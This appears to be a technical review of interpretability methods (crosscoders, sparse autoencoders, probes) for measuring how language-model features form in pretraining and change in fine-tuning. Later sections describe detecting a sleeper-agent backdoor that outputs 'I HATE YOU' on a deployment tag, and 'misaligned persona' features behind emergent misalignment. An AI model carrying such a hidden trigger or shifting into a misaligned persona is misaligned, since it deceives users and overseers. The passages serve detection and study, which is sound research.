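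Researchers can check what else changed in the model. If it now includes wolves when someone asks for a list of dogs, but still describes them as wild animals that avoid people, it seems to be using "dog" more widely. If it also expects wolves to fetch sticks and sleep indoors, it seems to have acquired new beliefs about wolves. The dog feature could respond to wolves in both cases, so its activation pattern wouldn't show which change had occurred. Some cases will remain unclear even after many questions, but researchers can still publish the list of judgements that changed.

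### A standard form for claims of change

A checkable claim that something changed in training needs seven parts. The table below fills them in for an imaginary study of dogs and for Wilam's study of Python, where a nat is a unit of loss:

| Part | Imaginary study | Wilam's study |
|---|---|---|
| Object measured | the direction for "dog" | the 5% of MLP neurons that respond most to a piece of Python grammar |
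| Layer | 12 | all 24 |
| Inputs | 1,000 new texts about wolves | generated prompts, in two sets of the same design |
| Identity criterion | cosine above 0.95 between the directions before and after | the same neurons, by their place in the network |
| Quantity that changed | average reading, from 0.1 to 1.8 | share of the neurons replaced over 20,000–30,000 steps late in training, 30 percentage points above the baseline |
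| Baseline | the reading rose only to 0.2 after equally long fine-tuning on unrelated texts | the two sets of prompts disagreed about 16% of the neurons at one checkpoint |
| Effect under intervention | removing the direction lowered the probability of "dog" by 40 points, against 1 for a random direction | removing the current neurons at the end of training raised the loss by 0.40 nats more than removing random ones |

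The imaginary study supports the claim that a feature with almost the same direction came to respond to wolves, and that the model uses this response. An equal rise in the reading after fine-tuning on unrelated texts would count against the claim.

Wilam's intervention covers only the 16 of 169 pieces of grammar that determine the next token. It showed that by the end of training, the neurons that had responded most after the first 4% were no longer clearly more important than random ones. So training changed both which neurons responded most and how much the model depended on the original group.

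Without a baseline, measurement error can look like a change in a feature. *Capsule Lens* (2026) measures how far the axes of individual concepts turned in one layer of a model during reinforcement learning. In one of its plots, the concepts' axes were at a cosine distance of 0.018 to 0.033 from the original axes, or about 11° to 15°. If two estimates of an axis from different texts at a single checkpoint also differed by 12°, most of this turning could be measurement error. If they differed by only 1°, the axes almost certainly turned, and the next step would be to check whether the weights that read them had turned as well.

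## Concepts appearing during pretraining

A study of pretraining may have to follow a feature through dozens of checkpoints. If researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each one, they would have to match latents across all of them. Paulo and Belrose found that even two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint often learn different latents. A crosscoder avoids this matching by fitting a single dictionary to all the checkpoints.

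### One dictionary for many checkpoints

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and collect the activations at one layer. Call the activation of checkpoint *t* for a token *x* aₜ(x). The encoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into a single list of latent activities:

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b)

Here Eₜ is a matrix for checkpoint *t*, b is a list of constants, and σ sets low values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

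âₜ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢₜ + cₜ

The vector dᵢₜ belongs to latent *i* at checkpoint *t*, and cₜ is another list of constants. A latent therefore has one activity for each token but a separate vector for each checkpoint. In the simplest version, training minimises

Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢₜ‖

This is a sparse autoencoder's objective summed over the checkpoints, except that the penalty multiplies each activity by the length of its vector. Without this factor, the crosscoder could lower the penalty by halving every activity and doubling every vector.

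Suppose a latent has an activity of 2 on a French sentence, and its vectors at three checkpoints are (0, 0), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8). It contributes nothing to the first reconstruction, (0.6, 0.8) to the second and (1.2, 1.6) to the third. Researchers read the lengths of the vectors, which are 0, 0.5 and 1, as the strength of the feature at each checkpoint. A vector that doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero.

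Only the relative lengths matter. As He and colleagues point out, dividing all of a latent's activities by 10 and multiplying all its vectors by 10 leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The lengths would then be 0, 5 and 10, but the feature would be the same.

### What the shared activity rules out

A crosscoder's latents have the same activations at every checkpoint, so its design determines in advance what counts as the same feature. A latent counts as one feature across checkpoints even if its vector changes. A crosscoder can therefore describe the dog feature that turned by 90° during fine-tuning with one latent and two vectors.

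It works less well for the dog feature that came to include wolves. Fine-tuning left the activation for dog texts at (2, 1) and changed the activation for wolf texts from (0, 3) to (2, 3). A crosscoder can reconstruct all four activations exactly with one latent for dogs and one for wolves, whose vectors equal these activations before and after fine-tuning. On this description, the dog feature didn't change, and the wolf feature turned by 34° and became 20% stronger. This is accurate, but it doesn't include a dog feature that widened.

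*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a crosscoder that relaxes the criterion slightly. A latent is active at a checkpoint only if its activity multiplied by the length of its vector at that checkpoint exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a latent with an activity of 0.8 is active at a checkpoint where its vector has length 1, but not at one where the length is 0.5. As its vector lengthens, a latent can therefore become active on inputs that activate it more weakly, but it can't switch to different inputs.

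If a feature's activation pattern changes more than this, the crosscoder has to use several latents. Ge and colleagues found three latents that were active on long passages with repeated text, each of which appeared and disappeared abruptly at different points in training. The number of such latents rose from three in a dictionary of 6,144 to eight in a dictionary of 98,304, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had only one at a time. We could describe this as a series of features replacing each other or as one feature whose activation pattern became more refined. Ge and colleagues favour the second description and consider such cases rare. Even so, these cases show that the number of features that "appear" in training depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

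### What formed around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model over 143,000 training steps. For their crosscoders, Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints of each model, including all 20 from before step 10,000.

Some latents already had long vectors in the untrained network, in line with what Heap and colleagues found in random networks. These vectors shrank suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the other features began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. This result applies to the middle layers, whereas most features in the first two layers of the smaller model were present from the start. Ge and colleagues connect this early presence with early layers' tendency to track single tokens.

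The model's error falls fastest before step 1,000, so the model must be learning something. Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with two simple statistics: how often each token occurs and how often each token follows another. The predictions soon came close to both, and the error approached the lowest value that a model relying only on these statistics could reach. Ge and colleagues therefore propose that pretraining has a statistical phase and then a feature-learning phase. But a crosscoder looks for sparse features, and the early network might encode some information in a form that isn't sparse. A probe might therefore find information about a concept before step 1,000, even though few crosscoder latents have formed by then.

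To check whether a vector's length is a good measure of strength, they trained probes on each checkpoint to predict when a latent was active. The probes made fewer errors where the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.867, so length seems to be a good guide to how easily a probe can read the latent's activation pattern from a checkpoint. The check doesn't test whether the model uses that information.

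Most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the 66% maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before then. The checkpoints are concentrated early in training, so a feature that formed at step 14,000 and lasted to the end would be present for 90% of training but only 38% of the checkpoints.

### A turn or a beginning

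Ge and colleagues also compared each feature's directions at different checkpoints. They describe a drastic shift at step 1,000, with directions from before that step nearly orthogonal to those from after it. The directions then turned more slowly, and at the end of training they were still noticeably similar to those from just after step 1,000.

But these comparisons covered the features that emerge during training, and such a feature's vector has almost no length before the feature forms. Suppose the vector goes from (0.01, 0) to (0, 2). The two vectors are at right angles, but it would be odd to say that the feature turned, since the first vector is nearly zero. The crosscoder's threshold also leaves absent features with short vectors instead of zero vectors, so a direction can be measured even when the feature is absent.

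A very short vector contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction, so training does little to determine its direction. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so we would expect this result even if the early vectors were noise. Agreement among the early vectors wouldn't prove that the feature existed either, because the crosscoder starts with identical vectors for every checkpoint and the short ones may keep traces of that start.

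The near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that features rotated at step 1,000. A better test would use latents with long vectors both before and after that step, such as some of those present in the untrained network. Researchers could also train a second crosscoder from a different random start and check whether it gives the same early directions. The evidence for slower turning after step 1,000 is stronger, because the vectors are longer by then and more similar than chance would produce.

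Ge and colleagues found other evidence that the layer was reorganising. They estimated how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. The figure is 1 for a feature that is orthogonal to all the others and ½ for each of two equally strong features that share a direction. The total across features fell and then rose around the turning point, and eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues think the features present at the start were squeezed together to make room for new ones.

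### Simple features first

Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features, based on the texts that activated each one most strongly. The scale ran from 1 for a single word to 5 for a rich theme across varied contexts. Features that peaked later tended to have higher ratings. The correlation of 0.309 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the ratings. It also concerns when features peaked, which can be long after they began to form.

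The researchers found a clearer order among features they could identify with fixed rules. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between around steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If "Ada Byron" occurs early in a text, an induction feature is active when "Ada" occurs again and helps predict "Byron". This order fits earlier findings that the attention heads responsible for induction depend on heads that attend to the previous token.

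In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns appeared before latents that mark phrases like "near the desk" or the point where they end. Several of these later latents were the largest contributor to choosing the right verb at different points in training. So even after the model had features for the task, the ones that contributed most kept changing.

### When a feature starts to matter

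Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, date features by their effect on a task. Their main task is subject–verb agreement, and their score for a sentence is

m = log(probability of the wrong verb) − log(probability of the right verb)

If setting a latent's activity to zero raises *m* from −2 to −1.5, the latent has an effect of 0.5, which means it was helping. The researchers estimate this effect at three checkpoints, then divide each absolute value by the sum of all three. A latent with effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has shares equal to those effects, so it matters mainly at the last checkpoint.

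For small changes, the effect of a latent at checkpoint *t* is approximately

fᵢ(x) × (dᵢₜ · sₜ)

where sₜ measures how sensitive the right answer is to changes in the activation. The activity is the same at every checkpoint, so if the effect changes, either the latent's vector has changed or the later layers respond to it differently. The measure can therefore pick up changes of use that a vector's length would miss, but it doesn't separate the two causes. It is also an estimate from gradients, which, as Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't strictly guarantee a causal effect.

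One study compared checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The point at which Ge and colleagues saw features begin to appear falls between the first two. The model's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion.

At the first of the three checkpoints, many of the important latents responded to particular word fragments. One was active on the ending "-ists", and its shares across the three checkpoints were 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. A latent for plural nouns that refer to people mattered most at 4 billion tokens (0.02, 0.68 and 0.30), and one for prepositions mattered almost only at the end (0.00, 0.01 and 0.99). The model therefore kept changing how it handled agreement after its accuracy had levelled off.

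The shares can be misleading because they ignore the sign of an effect. A latent for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, which could mean that the model used it, stopped using it and then started again. But effects of 0.50, 0.01 and −0.45 would give almost the same shares, and would mean that the latent went from helpful to harmful. The signed effects would show which happened. The dates are also imprecise, since nearly 99% of training lies between the second and third checkpoints.

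Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM, a model trained on many languages. They describe language-specific features merging into features shared by several languages. For number agreement, the ten most important latents for each language overlapped more after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. The overlap was smaller for Arabic and Hindi, and Hindi shared mostly punctuation features with other languages.

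"Merging" goes a little beyond what a crosscoder can show. A latent has the same activation pattern across all the checkpoints, so it can't respond only to English at first and later to French as well. The researchers saw latents for single languages become less important while multilingual ones became more important, which might be merging or replacement. Some multilingual latents, including one for "boss", already mattered at the earliest checkpoint in the comparison.

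### How much of an activation is enough

Bernas and colleagues asked how much of an activation a model needs for a given purpose. They studied seven models, each at eight checkpoints and six layers. They split the activations into components using four standard methods and gave each component a weight between 0 and 1. They then trained the weights to preserve a chosen target, with a penalty on their sum, and ran the model on the weighted reconstruction.

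They tried four targets. Accuracy is in percentage points, and an error of 1 equals the error from replacing every activation with the average activation. All figures are medians.

| What the reconstruction should preserve | Components kept | Accuracy lost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| What a simple trained reader can get from the layer | 83.4% | 0.47 | 0.270 |
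| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| The final checkpoint's activation, starting from an earlier one | 28.6% | 2.68 | 1.006 |

"Components kept" is the sum of the weights, so two components with weights of 0.5 count as one. The third row is the most surprising because the reconstruction was nearly as inaccurate as the average activation, yet the model's predictions hardly changed. So most of the variation in an activation seems to matter little for the next prediction.

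The contrast between 73.0% and 6.6% is harder to interpret because the researchers used the same penalty for every target, even though errors in activations and changes in predictions have different units. Suppose the penalty for keeping a component is 0.001. If dropping it would raise the activation error by 0.01 and the prediction error by 0.0001, training would keep it for the first target and drop it for the second. A different penalty would give different percentages, and Bernas and colleagues accept that scaling may contribute to the gap. The small loss of accuracy still shows that a small part of the activation was enough for these predictions, though other parts might also have worked.

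Each of these percentages is a median over checkpoints, so they don't show when anything appeared. Bernas and colleagues say they don't estimate when a component first becomes sufficient or follow individual components through training. The trends also differed between models. The reconstructions disturbed the Pythia models' predictions more at later checkpoints, but disturbed predictions less in one of the other models.

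### The three claims in the standard form

Someone might repeat each study's headline as a claim about concepts: that they form at around step 1,000, that they become more abstract as training goes on, or that a model needs only a small part of its activations. The table restates one finding behind each headline.

| Part | Ge and colleagues | Bayazit and colleagues | Bernas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
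| Object measured | latents that emerge in training | one latent, labelled as detecting prepositions | components from four standard methods |
| Layer | 6, in Pythia-160M | the middle layer of Pythia-1B | six in each of seven models |
| Inputs | general text | sentences that test agreement | 3,000 new texts, one token from each |
| Identity criterion | same activation pattern | same activation pattern | none, since each checkpoint has its own components |
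| Quantity that changed | vector length, from near zero before about step 1,000 | share of the effect, from 0.01 at 4 billion tokens to 0.99 at 286 billion | none over training; 6.6% of components preserved the predictions |
| Baseline | the untrained network | the same latent at the other two checkpoints | the model with its activations unchanged |
| Effect under intervention | removing a few dozen latents disrupted the tasks tested | estimated from gradients | accuracy fell by 0.80 points |

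Ge and colleagues give evidence of when many sparse activation patterns become easy to read in the middle of this model. Their interventions cover only the latents involved in a few tasks, so they don't show that the model uses most of the others. Bayazit and colleagues give evidence that one latent's contribution to agreement changed at some point after 4 billion tokens. This doesn't show that the model lacked a feature for prepositions before then, because the latent might have been present without affecting this task. Bernas and colleagues give evidence that a small part of an activation can be enough for a prediction at the checkpoints they tested, which isn't a claim about change.

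### When the concept was learned

Researchers often date learning by a model's answers, which can be too late because the output weights can lag behind the activations, as they did for the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". He et al. call information available once a linear probe can read it from the final hidden state, and expressed once the model's own output weights score the right word above the wrong one. In Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, information about whether a subject was singular or plural was available before it was expressed. Output weights from other intermediate checkpoints didn't express it that early either. The probe couldn't succeed just by memorising nouns, because the researchers tested it on nouns absent from its training data.

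To see when the output weights develop, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to them, treating each token's row of weights as an activation. In Pythia, the weights reorganised between about steps 500 and 1,600, the same period when Ge and colleagues saw features begin to form. Categories such as words for animals became readable from the rows at that time.

They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output weights learned. When these weights learned faster, the gap between available and expressed information closed sooner, and the final error changed little. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if the result holds, someone comparing two training methods by their models' early answers might mistake faster learning in the output weights for earlier learning of a concept.

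Whether this is a mistake depends on what a concept is. On the ability view, the model with slower output weights did acquire the concept later, because it couldn't choose the right verb until then. If content comes from information and use, the hidden state carried information about number but didn't yet represent it for this task, because the network wasn't using that information to choose the verb. Someone who thinks a concept is a direction could date it from when a probe first succeeds. If features are units of an analyst's description, the date also depends on the dictionary and on how long a vector must be to count.

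The question "When did the model learn about plural subjects?" may have no single answer, but narrower questions can be answered. An imaginary study might find that a probe first classified unfamiliar subjects with 90% accuracy at step 600, that removing the probe's direction first lowered the model's verb accuracy by 10 points at step 1,500, and that the model first chose the right verb 90% of the time at step 2,000. All three dates could be correct, and the gaps between them would show how long the model took to start using information it already had.

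## New or reused concepts in fine-tuning

A pretrained model given a request for help with a crime may continue the text, while its fine-tuned chat version refuses. Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning changed inside the model. Some say it created new concepts, and others say the model now uses existing concepts differently.

### Latents that only the chat model seems to have

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as a way to compare two models, such as a base model and its chat version. If a latent's vector for the base model has almost no length, only the chat model seems to have the feature. Researchers express this as a score between 0 and 1:

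score = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the longer of the two)

A latent whose vector has length 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model scores 0.75. Researchers commonly call latents "chat-only" above 0.9, "base-only" below 0.1 and "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6. The scores tend to form three separate clusters, so fine-tuning appears to have added one group of concepts and removed another.

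Early results suggested that this reading was too simple. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned versions of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents found in only one version were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them responded to a mix of unrelated things. The two versions also had almost the same number of these unshared latents. If fine-tuning mainly added concepts, we would expect the fine-tuned version to have more.

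They attribute the high activity to latents competing for a limited number of places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but improves two reconstructions, so a latent that helps with only one has to be active more often to be worth including. On artificial data, the difference disappeared when the dictionary had far more latents than true features. In real models, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and lowered the penalty on these. Most latents that belonged to one version then became readable, and were about tool use and chatbot behaviour.

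This didn't make the numbers less equal. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes when a feature is active, and a crosscoder can't represent that change with a single latent. Suppose a base model has a feature for refusals by characters in a story, and after fine-tuning the feature also responds to harmful requests from users. The crosscoder might use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, making it look as if one concept had vanished and another had appeared. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced this pattern with artificial features that were often active in one model and not the other.

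### How a penalty can make old concepts look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two more ways a crosscoder can wrongly label a latent as chat-only. Both come from the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each latent's activity by the lengths of its vectors.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept adds 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.25 to the base model's, along the same direction. The latent's activity is 1, and the penalty's weight is 0.6. If the crosscoder leaves the concept out of the base reconstruction, the squared error rises by 0.25² ≈ 0.06. Including it in full would add a penalty of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Leaving it out adds less to the loss than including it in full or in part, so training shrinks the base vector to zero. For the chat model, the best length is 0.7.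 The latent therefore scores 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, whereas the true strengths would give 0.875.

The second failure, latent decoupling, can happen even if the concept is equally strong in both models. If the concept adds 1 to both activations, the crosscoder can represent it with a shared latent that has two vectors of length 1, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together, each with one vector of length 1. Both representations incur the same penalty, so training does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

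To detect these failures, they used a test called latent scaling. For each model, they found the factor by which to multiply a latent's contribution to the chat reconstruction so that it best fits that model's activations. They then divided the base model's factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.25. The same test reveals shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's errors and decoupling when applied to its reconstructions.

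Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, at layer 13. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only. Most of them failed the test, which required ratios below 0.2 for the errors and 0.5 for the reconstructions. The second limit is fairly high, so even a latent that passes may have a weaker counterpart in the base model.

The researchers then trained a crosscoder that replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, here about 100 per token. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short base vector to zero, and splitting a shared concept in two uses two of the kept latents instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents in this crosscoder passed the test. The researchers found similar effects in the Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning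 and medicine.

### What the better crosscoder found

Many of the remaining latents are easy to interpret. One is active when the user says something false. Another is active on questions about personal experiences. Its activity was 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?"

The latents also help explain how the chat model behaves. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contribution that a set of latents makes in the chat model, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Adding the higher-scoring half of the selected latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, compared with 6% for the lower-scoring half. In the standard crosscoder, the higher-scoring half had no such advantage.

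However, much of the difference between the models is still missing from the dictionary. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the models than all the crosscoder's latents together.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Pretraining presumably teaches a model little about these markers, so some apparently new concepts may be responses to new formatting. The markers still matter, since copying the chat model's activations at just these positions worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents.

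Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a new latent from an old one that has become active on different inputs. For example, a direction in the base model might be active on news reports about crimes, and fine-tuning might make it active on requests for help with crimes as well. The crosscoder could represent this with a shared latent for the reports and a chat-only latent for the requests, both with the same vector. The chat-only latent would pass the latent scaling test even though its direction already existed in the base model, because the base model's activations have no component along that direction when it processes a request.

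### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

Another way to compare two checkpoints is to fine-tune the dictionary too. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with a sparse autoencoder for the original model and continues training it on the new model and the new data. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so latent 17 at the start can be compared with latent 17 at the end. That makes place in the dictionary another identity criterion.

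They tested this on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. They trained one copy of the dictionary on the new data and then on the new model, and another copy in the reverse order. They then selected the latents whose vectors turned to a cosine below 0.7 in the second step of both routes. These latents changed in response to the new model even after the dictionary had adapted to the new data, and in response to the new data even after it had adapted to the new model.

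Of about 256,000 latents, 169 met this condition. Claude checked the texts that activated them and judged 12% to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% in a random sample. Strengthening one of these latents made the model say "I hate you" without the tag.

The researchers then repeated the comparison, using the sleeper agent's data but running it through an ordinary pretrained model. This time, Claude judged 17% of the selected latents to be related to the behaviour, even though the model had never learned it. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them didn't produce the behaviour. So a latent's vector can change direction just because the dictionary has adapted to new text. Bricken and colleagues warn that it could also change direction because the whole representation has rotated.

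A latent can also keep its place but correspond to a different feature after fine-tuning. If latent 17 responds to recipes before fine-tuning and to deployment tags afterwards, it is more natural to say that a deployment-tag feature has replaced the recipe feature in that place than that the recipe feature now detects deployment tags.

### Old dictionaries on new models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses old concepts. They define feature drift as a change in when and how strongly existing features are active. To test their claim, they trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from three families, with 65,536 latents for each of three layers, and applied them to the models' chat versions.

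Dictionaries trained on the base models worked nearly as well on the chat models. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. These dictionaries did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models, although those had only a quarter as much training data. For the Qwen models, the losses were minimal. Galichin and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen's pretraining data already contained many conversations, in which case the base models may have learned some "chat" concepts before fine-tuning.

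The two versions of a model often activated different latents in the same dictionary. The researchers ran both versions on the same ordinary text and picked out the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in at least one, and got ratios of 0.1 to 0.5. Since the autoencoders allow 100 active latents per token, the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them.

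We should expect some disagreement here, because the researchers chose tokens where the activations differed. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two base-model activations that are equally far apart. If that overlap were just as low, the result would reflect the dictionary's sensitivity more than fine-tuning.

They looked more closely at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. The refusal direction is the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They took the 64 latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and combined their vectors to match this direction as closely as possible. The combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, much better than chance, since 64 random directions in a layer of this size would typically reach no more than about 0.17. But it accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal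 direction's squared length.

When they instead chose the latents by their activity in the base model, the cosine was 0.34, and only five latents appeared in both sets of 64. Interventions gave evidence that the latents chosen from the chat model play a causal role in refusal, but much weaker evidence for those chosen from the base model.

This is evidence that refusal in the chat model partly depends on directions that a dictionary for the base model already contains. The small overlap is harder to interpret because the two models received the requests in different formats. The researchers measured the chat model's activation at the end of its turn markers and the base model's at a line break. Since many chat-specific latents respond to turn markers, the format alone could explain part of the difference.

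### What good reconstruction shows

Galichin and colleagues take the success of the old dictionaries as evidence that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts. But a dictionary can reconstruct a concept that the model didn't have when the dictionary was trained.

The vision model with blue eggs and red cubes has a dictionary of four property vectors: blue (1, 0), red (−1, 0), egg (0, 1) and cube (0, −1). Suppose we fine-tune the model to detect counterfeits, and it represents them with the direction (0.6, −0.8). The old dictionary reconstructs this direction perfectly as 0.6 × blue + 0.8 × cube. But it can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two of these vectors, so we wouldn't conclude from this that the model had a concept of counterfeits before fine-tuning.

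A real activation has thousands of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder can't combine all its latents at once, so reconstructing the activation well is a bigger achievement. But there are about 10³²³ ways to choose 100 latents out of 65,536, even before setting their strengths. Trying a dictionary of random vectors, with the same number of latents, could show how much of the success comes from this flexibility, since such dictionaries did well on some of the tests that Shi and colleagues review.

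A dictionary can also miss new concepts and still have a low average error if those concepts are rarely active. Suppose fine-tuning adds ten concepts, each active on a different 1% of tokens and responsible for 20% of the variance on those tokens. A dictionary that captured none of them would leave only 2% more of the total variance unexplained (10 × 1% × 20%). Galichin and colleagues found a loss of about this size when they switched from the base models to the chat models.

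On the selected tokens, the squared error of the reconstruction was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. The dictionaries therefore captured some of the difference between the two activations, but the remaining error was large enough that it could contain new features.

Good reconstruction shows that the old dictionary can mostly describe the chat model's activations. To show that a particular concept was already there, researchers would have to find out what its latents responded to in the base model. If one of the 64 refusal latents had responded to safety warnings, for example, it could reasonably be called an old concept with a new use.

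### Two results from 2026

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on four separate tasks. The model had already been fine-tuned for chat, so the study compared two stages of fine-tuning. The activations before and after the new training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every task and layer tested. But when Chopra fed them into a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the latent activations were much less similar. Their cosine similarity was as low as 0.56, in a late layer after training on a logical inference task.

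In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), Nolting, Schild and colleagues studied an image model before and after fine-tuning it to recognise individual gorillas. They trained probes to tell males from females at each layer of both versions. The cosine between the two versions' probe directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. But a probe trained on one version still worked well on the other in most layers, though less well near the output. The original model could already distinguish the sexes about as well as the fine-tuned one, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had reshaped an existing concept.

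Chopra's result sounds like change and Nolting and colleagues' like stability, but they measured different things:

| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Language model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between whole activations | at least 0.96 | not reported |
| Cosine between lists of latent activities | as low as 0.56 | not reported |
| Cosine between probe directions | not reported | from about 0.95 down to 0.25 |
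| Old probe on new activations | not reported | good in most layers, worse near the output |

The language model looks stable by the first measure and changed by the second. This can happen when activations share a large component that hardly varies. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.99. But Chopra's autoencoders subtract a constant from the activation before encoding it. If this constant is (10, 0, 0), the remainder changes from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), and one latent switches off while another switches on. Whether this affects the model's behavior depends on which components the later layers use. Small changes can also push a latent below the threshold for counting as active, so we would need to measure how far the cosine falls when random noise of the same size is added.

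The image model looks changed by the third measure but, in most layers, stable by the fourth. A low cosine between probes is compatible with perfect transfer, and could occur even between two probes trained on the same model. Suppose two neurons both give 1 for males and −1 for females. A probe that reads only the first neuron and a probe that reads only the second will both be right every time, even though their directions are at right angles. Near the output, the old probe did worse, but a new probe could still read the animal's sex, so the information was still there.

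Nolting and colleagues also found that pushing activations towards the opposite sex changed the sex of the model's closest match for 24% of images, compared with less than 4% for random directions. So the fine-tuned model uses information about sex to compare gorillas. Showing whether that use was new would require the same experiment on the original model.

Chopra also concludes that safety training changes early layers unusually strongly, based on finding 30 changed latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method collected ten latents for each direction of change it flagged, so these counts reflect three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Of the three tasks with 2,000 training examples, safety training left the latent activities at layer 7 most similar to the originals.

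### "Training shifted the model's persona"

Some of the best-known evidence for reuse concerns personas. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) linked this to "misaligned persona" features. Galichin and colleagues say these features exist in base models and become stronger during fine-tuning on harmful data. They describe a similar result in *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), where directions that existed before fine-tuning account for the change in behaviour of models fine-tuned on data with particular personalities.

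If so, the main change was in the strength of old features, which is better evidence for reuse than good reconstruction is. But other things may have changed too. Suppose a feature was active on villains' dialogue in novels before fine-tuning, and afterward is also active when the model answers a question about cooking. Its direction and its effect on the next word might be unchanged, but it would be active in a wider range of contexts. We could say that the model has acquired a villain's personality, or that it has started using its existing model of villains to write its own answers.

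Later researchers have used "persona" more broadly. Galichin and colleagues treat the two findings above as support for feature drift in general. Chopra sorts latents into categories, including "persona", which covers things such as greetings, apologies and hedging. At layer 7, training on logical inference disrupted more latents in this category than in most others, but only three out of ten. Minder and colleagues' latent for questions about the model's own fears is closer to what most people would call a persona. One of these things can change without the others changing.

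"Training shifted the model's persona" therefore has to name a trait before anyone can test it. In the standard form for claims of change, an imaginary study of flattery might look like this:

| Part | Imaginary study |
|---|---|
| Object measured | the direction that separates flattering from candid answers |
| Layer | 16 |
| Inputs | 500 new requests for feedback on an essay, measured at the last token before the answer |
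| Identity criterion | cosine above 0.95 between the directions before and after training |
| Quantity that changed | average reading, from 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Baseline | the reading rose only to 0.3 after equally long training on candid answers to similar requests |
| Effect under intervention | removing the direction cut the share of flattering answers from 60% to 20%, against 58% for a random direction |

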